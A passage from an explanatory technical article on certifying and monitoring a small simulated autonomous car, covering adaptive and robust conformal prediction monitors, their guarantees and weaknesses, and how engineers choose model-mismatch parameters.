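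An engineer can also assume the size of the gap instead of measuring it. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) notes that the certificate then depends on the assumption being correct, and that cautious assumptions directly widen the certificate.

### Monitoring the car while it drives

Another approach is to correct the interval during deployment. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated F1Tenth car. A network predicts the next five states from the last five. The monitor then computes the predicted states' robustness against the requirement to stay more than 0.3 m from the walls, and raises an alarm if it is below a threshold C.

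Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts C after every step. With a target miss rate of ε = 10%, the working level ε_t changes by

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + 0.005·(ε − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the threshold and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers ε_t by 0.0045, which raises the threshold. A hit raises ε_t by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Once ε_t falls to zero, the threshold becomes infinite and no further miss is possible. The average miss rate over T steps is therefore at most 0.10 + 21/T, whatever the distribution does.

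This guarantee is weak for a short drive. The limit is 21% for the 185 monitored steps of a full simulated run, and it comes within one percentage point of the target only after 2,100 steps. The printed algorithm also compares each outcome with the current threshold, but the alarm used the threshold from five steps earlier. The proof therefore does not strictly cover the alarms, though the coverage that Lin and colleagues plot stays within the theoretical limits.

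Lin and colleagues also retrained the predictor on situations it had predicted badly. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct:

| Monitor | Recall, five beams missing | Precision | Recall, strong noise | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% | 85% | 90% | 79% |
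| Robust conformal | 45% | 87% | 63% | 87% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56% | 92% | 96% | 61% |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 79% |

With missing beams, the adaptive threshold alone caught no more violations than the ordinary one. Retraining the monitor increased the number caught and lengthened the average warning from 3.1 to 4.75 steps. But retraining needs data from the new conditions, so the car has to drive with missing beams first.

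Lin and colleagues report 37% coverage for the robust method with five beams missing, compared with 88% for the ordinary method. This is suspicious because the robust method must use a residual at least as large, so it should raise at least as many alarms and cover at least as many runs. The discrepancy suggests an error or a difference in the implementation, so the table is not good evidence against robust conformal prediction.

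Their other objection to it is stronger. They set τ to 0.08, but estimated the actual distance at 0.21 with five beams missing and 0.24 with strong noise. Both estimates exceed ε, so no robust interval with 90% coverage exists at those distances. The estimate was 0.14 even under the original conditions, though some of that is probably sampling error because the calibration set had only about 61 runs.

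A guarantee given before deployment lets an engineer decide whether the car should drive. But the adaptive method learns from its misses, and the first miss may be a crash. Its miss rate is also averaged over every step, including the easy ones on the straight. If a crash develops over five steps of a 185-step run, a monitor can miss all five and still have a miss rate below 3%. Even a monitor that raises an alarm at nine steps out of ten and ignores the tenth reaches 90% coverage.

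Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has the car's exact position and an error-free map. In the real hallway the lidar was the faulty part, so if the monitor had used lidar to locate the car, the reflections that caused the controller's errors could also have given the monitor a wrong position.

### Who sets the distribution and the distance

The mathematics does not determine D or τ. Hashemi and colleagues call τ a user-specified parameter. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* that τ is often not known exactly and is used to make the method more cautious. In practice, the engineers who want to deploy the system therefore choose these values, unless a regulator or customer does.

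Logs from similar vehicles can support the choice of D, for example by showing how fast people drive and where they start. Evidence for τ is harder to get. Hashemi and colleagues estimated it by comparing 300,000 trajectories from each system, which was feasible only because their "real" system was another simulation. The conformance test by Wang and colleagues requires less. If two systems meet a requirement with nearly the same probability, a failure bound carries over from one to the other. The test still needs samples from both systems, so some runs have to be on the real one.

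Engineers can also change the surroundings to fit the model. Covering the reflective surfaces raised the number of safe runs from 76 to 109 out of 120, with the same controllers and proofs. The claim then applies only to hallways without exposed reflective surfaces, a condition an inspector can check before the car drives.

A car this small is also easy to test directly. The 59 runs of a zero-failure test would take about seven minutes of driving. With a full-size car or an aircraft, a single failed run could kill someone, so the verifier has to rely more on simulation and on an estimate of how wrong the simulation may be.
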